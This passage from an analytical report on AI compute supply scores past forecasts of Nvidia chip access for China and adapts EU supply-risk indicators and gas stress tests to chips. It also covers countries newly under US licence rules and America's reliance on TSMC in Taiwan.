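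The methods from the worked example can be scored in the same way. For H200s, counting only owned compute gave zero, which was off by less than 100,000. The weighted estimate of 300,000 was too high by at least 200,000, and extending the trend was too high by about 900,000. For rented compute, the ranking is reversed. ChinaTalk estimated about 1.2 million H100e in November, so assuming rentals would stay at 1,026,000 was the most accurate. That result may not last, because the new rule's deadline for existing services is 17 February 2027.

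The error in the weighted estimate came from the 40% chance of arrival. Evidence for a lower chance already existed at the end of 2025, since Beijing had kept H20 sales close to zero after Washington licensed that chip again. A forecaster who set the chance at 10% because of that episode would have expected 75,000 H200s, close to the number implied by Nvidia's sales. The H200 could reasonably have been expected to sell better than the H20, since it is far stronger and Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million of them. Still, The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, as saying that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping.

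One year's outcome can't prove or disprove a probability estimate. If forecasters published their estimates before each decision, such as the one on rented compute due in February, they could compare those estimates with the outcomes over several years.

### Supply risk in raw materials and gas

The European Commission measures insecure supply for raw materials such as gallium and rare earths. Its supply-risk indicator begins with a measure of concentration:

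concentration = the sum, over supplying countries, of market share² × governance score × trade factor

Squaring the shares makes one dominant supplier count for more than several small ones. The governance score is higher for badly governed countries, and the trade factor is higher for countries that restrict exports. The Commission calculates this measure for the world's producers and for the EU's suppliers, and weights the two by how much the EU relies on imports. It then lowers the result if recycling or substitute materials could fill a gap.

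The sum of squared supplier shares would be a useful measure of concentration for chips, provided that analysts group suppliers by who can cut them off. If China's four channels are counted separately, their shares are 16%, 16%, 32% and 36%, and the squares add up to 0.28, where 1 would mean a single supplier. But American rules apply to legal imports, smuggled chips and rented compute alike. If these three count as one supplier with 68% of the total and domestic production as another with 32%, the sum rises to about 0.57. Using several channels protects Chinese companies if one route fails, but much less if Washington tightens its rules.

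The governance score would work badly because it measures things like the rule of law and political stability. The United States does well on these, so the indicator would rate American chips as a fairly safe supply for China. The trade factor would need to have most of the weight and reflect how a government treats a particular buyer, since American chips are a secure supply for Britain but not for China.

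Substitution also matters for compute, but it would need separate values for training and for serving users, because Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for much of the work of serving users but less easily for training large models. Recycling has no close equivalent, but chips last much longer than most factory materials, so a company that loses its supply of H100s can keep using the ones it has, while a car maker that loses its supply of gallium soon runs out. An indicator designed for annual consumption would therefore overstate the immediate harm of a shipment ban and understate the harm of losing rented compute.

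The Commission uses averages over several years and revises its list of critical materials about every three years, while BIS's rule on rented compute took effect three days after the agency filed it. This kind of indicator could help a forecaster estimate the long-run chance that a channel stays open, but it doesn't measure the number of chips and would not reflect a policy change until long after it happened.

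The EU's gas rules require each member state to check whether it could meet demand on an exceptionally cold day if its largest single piece of gas infrastructure failed. A similar stress test for compute would remove the largest amount of supply that a single decision could stop. In the worked example, an American decision to end both H200 sales and rentals would leave China with about 2.4 million of the expected 3.4 million H100e, or 70%. The test is a useful addition to a weighted estimate because it doesn't require guessing how likely the decision is.

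### Countries newly under licence

Supply is also contingent in some countries other than China. The November rule made new chips contingent for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and BIS can add more countries, as National Law Review notes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that if a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department may respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies.

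These countries design and make few or no advanced AI chips, so counting only domestic production would put their supply near zero. The stock in their data centres is a better starting point, but who owns the chips matters as much as where they are. Because the rule exempts American-owned buyers whose suppliers report to BIS, the formula should assign a higher probability of arrival to new chips for an American company's data centre in Johor than to chips for a Malaysian company's data centre there. Much of the capacity in Johor also serves foreign customers, so the total number of chips in Malaysia is a poor measure of what Malaysian companies can use.

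Better records may come from the importing countries. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If Malaysia published the totals, researchers could compare them with Nvidia's sales and with Chinese customs records of servers from Malaysia.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that building a full domestic AI industry is only partly feasible for almost every country, because two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced systems. They recommend negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional capacity and enough domestic control to run models, even if others train them. For a compute estimate, this suggests a separate figure, which may be small, for the chips that a government could keep running without foreign permission if access ended suddenly.

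### American dependence on Taiwan

The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI compute, according to the Institute for Progress, and its companies own most of the compute they use. But its supply of new chips depends heavily on TSMC, which has almost 90% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips and also packages nearly all the leading American AI chips. A blockade of Taiwan or a decision by Taiwan's government could stop most of this supply, so America's future chips are also contingent.

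If TSMC had stopped shipping at the start of 2026, the world would end the year with little more than 20 million H100e instead of the projected 53 million, not counting chips already in storage or in transit. American data centres would still be running all their existing chips, but more than half of the compute they expected to have by then wouldn't exist.

A halt in Taiwan would also strengthen China's relative position. SMIC makes Huawei's processors in China, so Huawei could continue production as long as it had memory and machine parts. Its estimated 880,000 H100e would be less than 3% of the world's new compute in a normal 2026, but most of it if TSMC stopped producing. China would lose compute too, because the Nvidia chips that its companies buy, smuggle and rent come from TSMC. The Commission's governance score would barely reflect this risk, because Taiwan is well governed and the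 main danger to its exports comes from outside.
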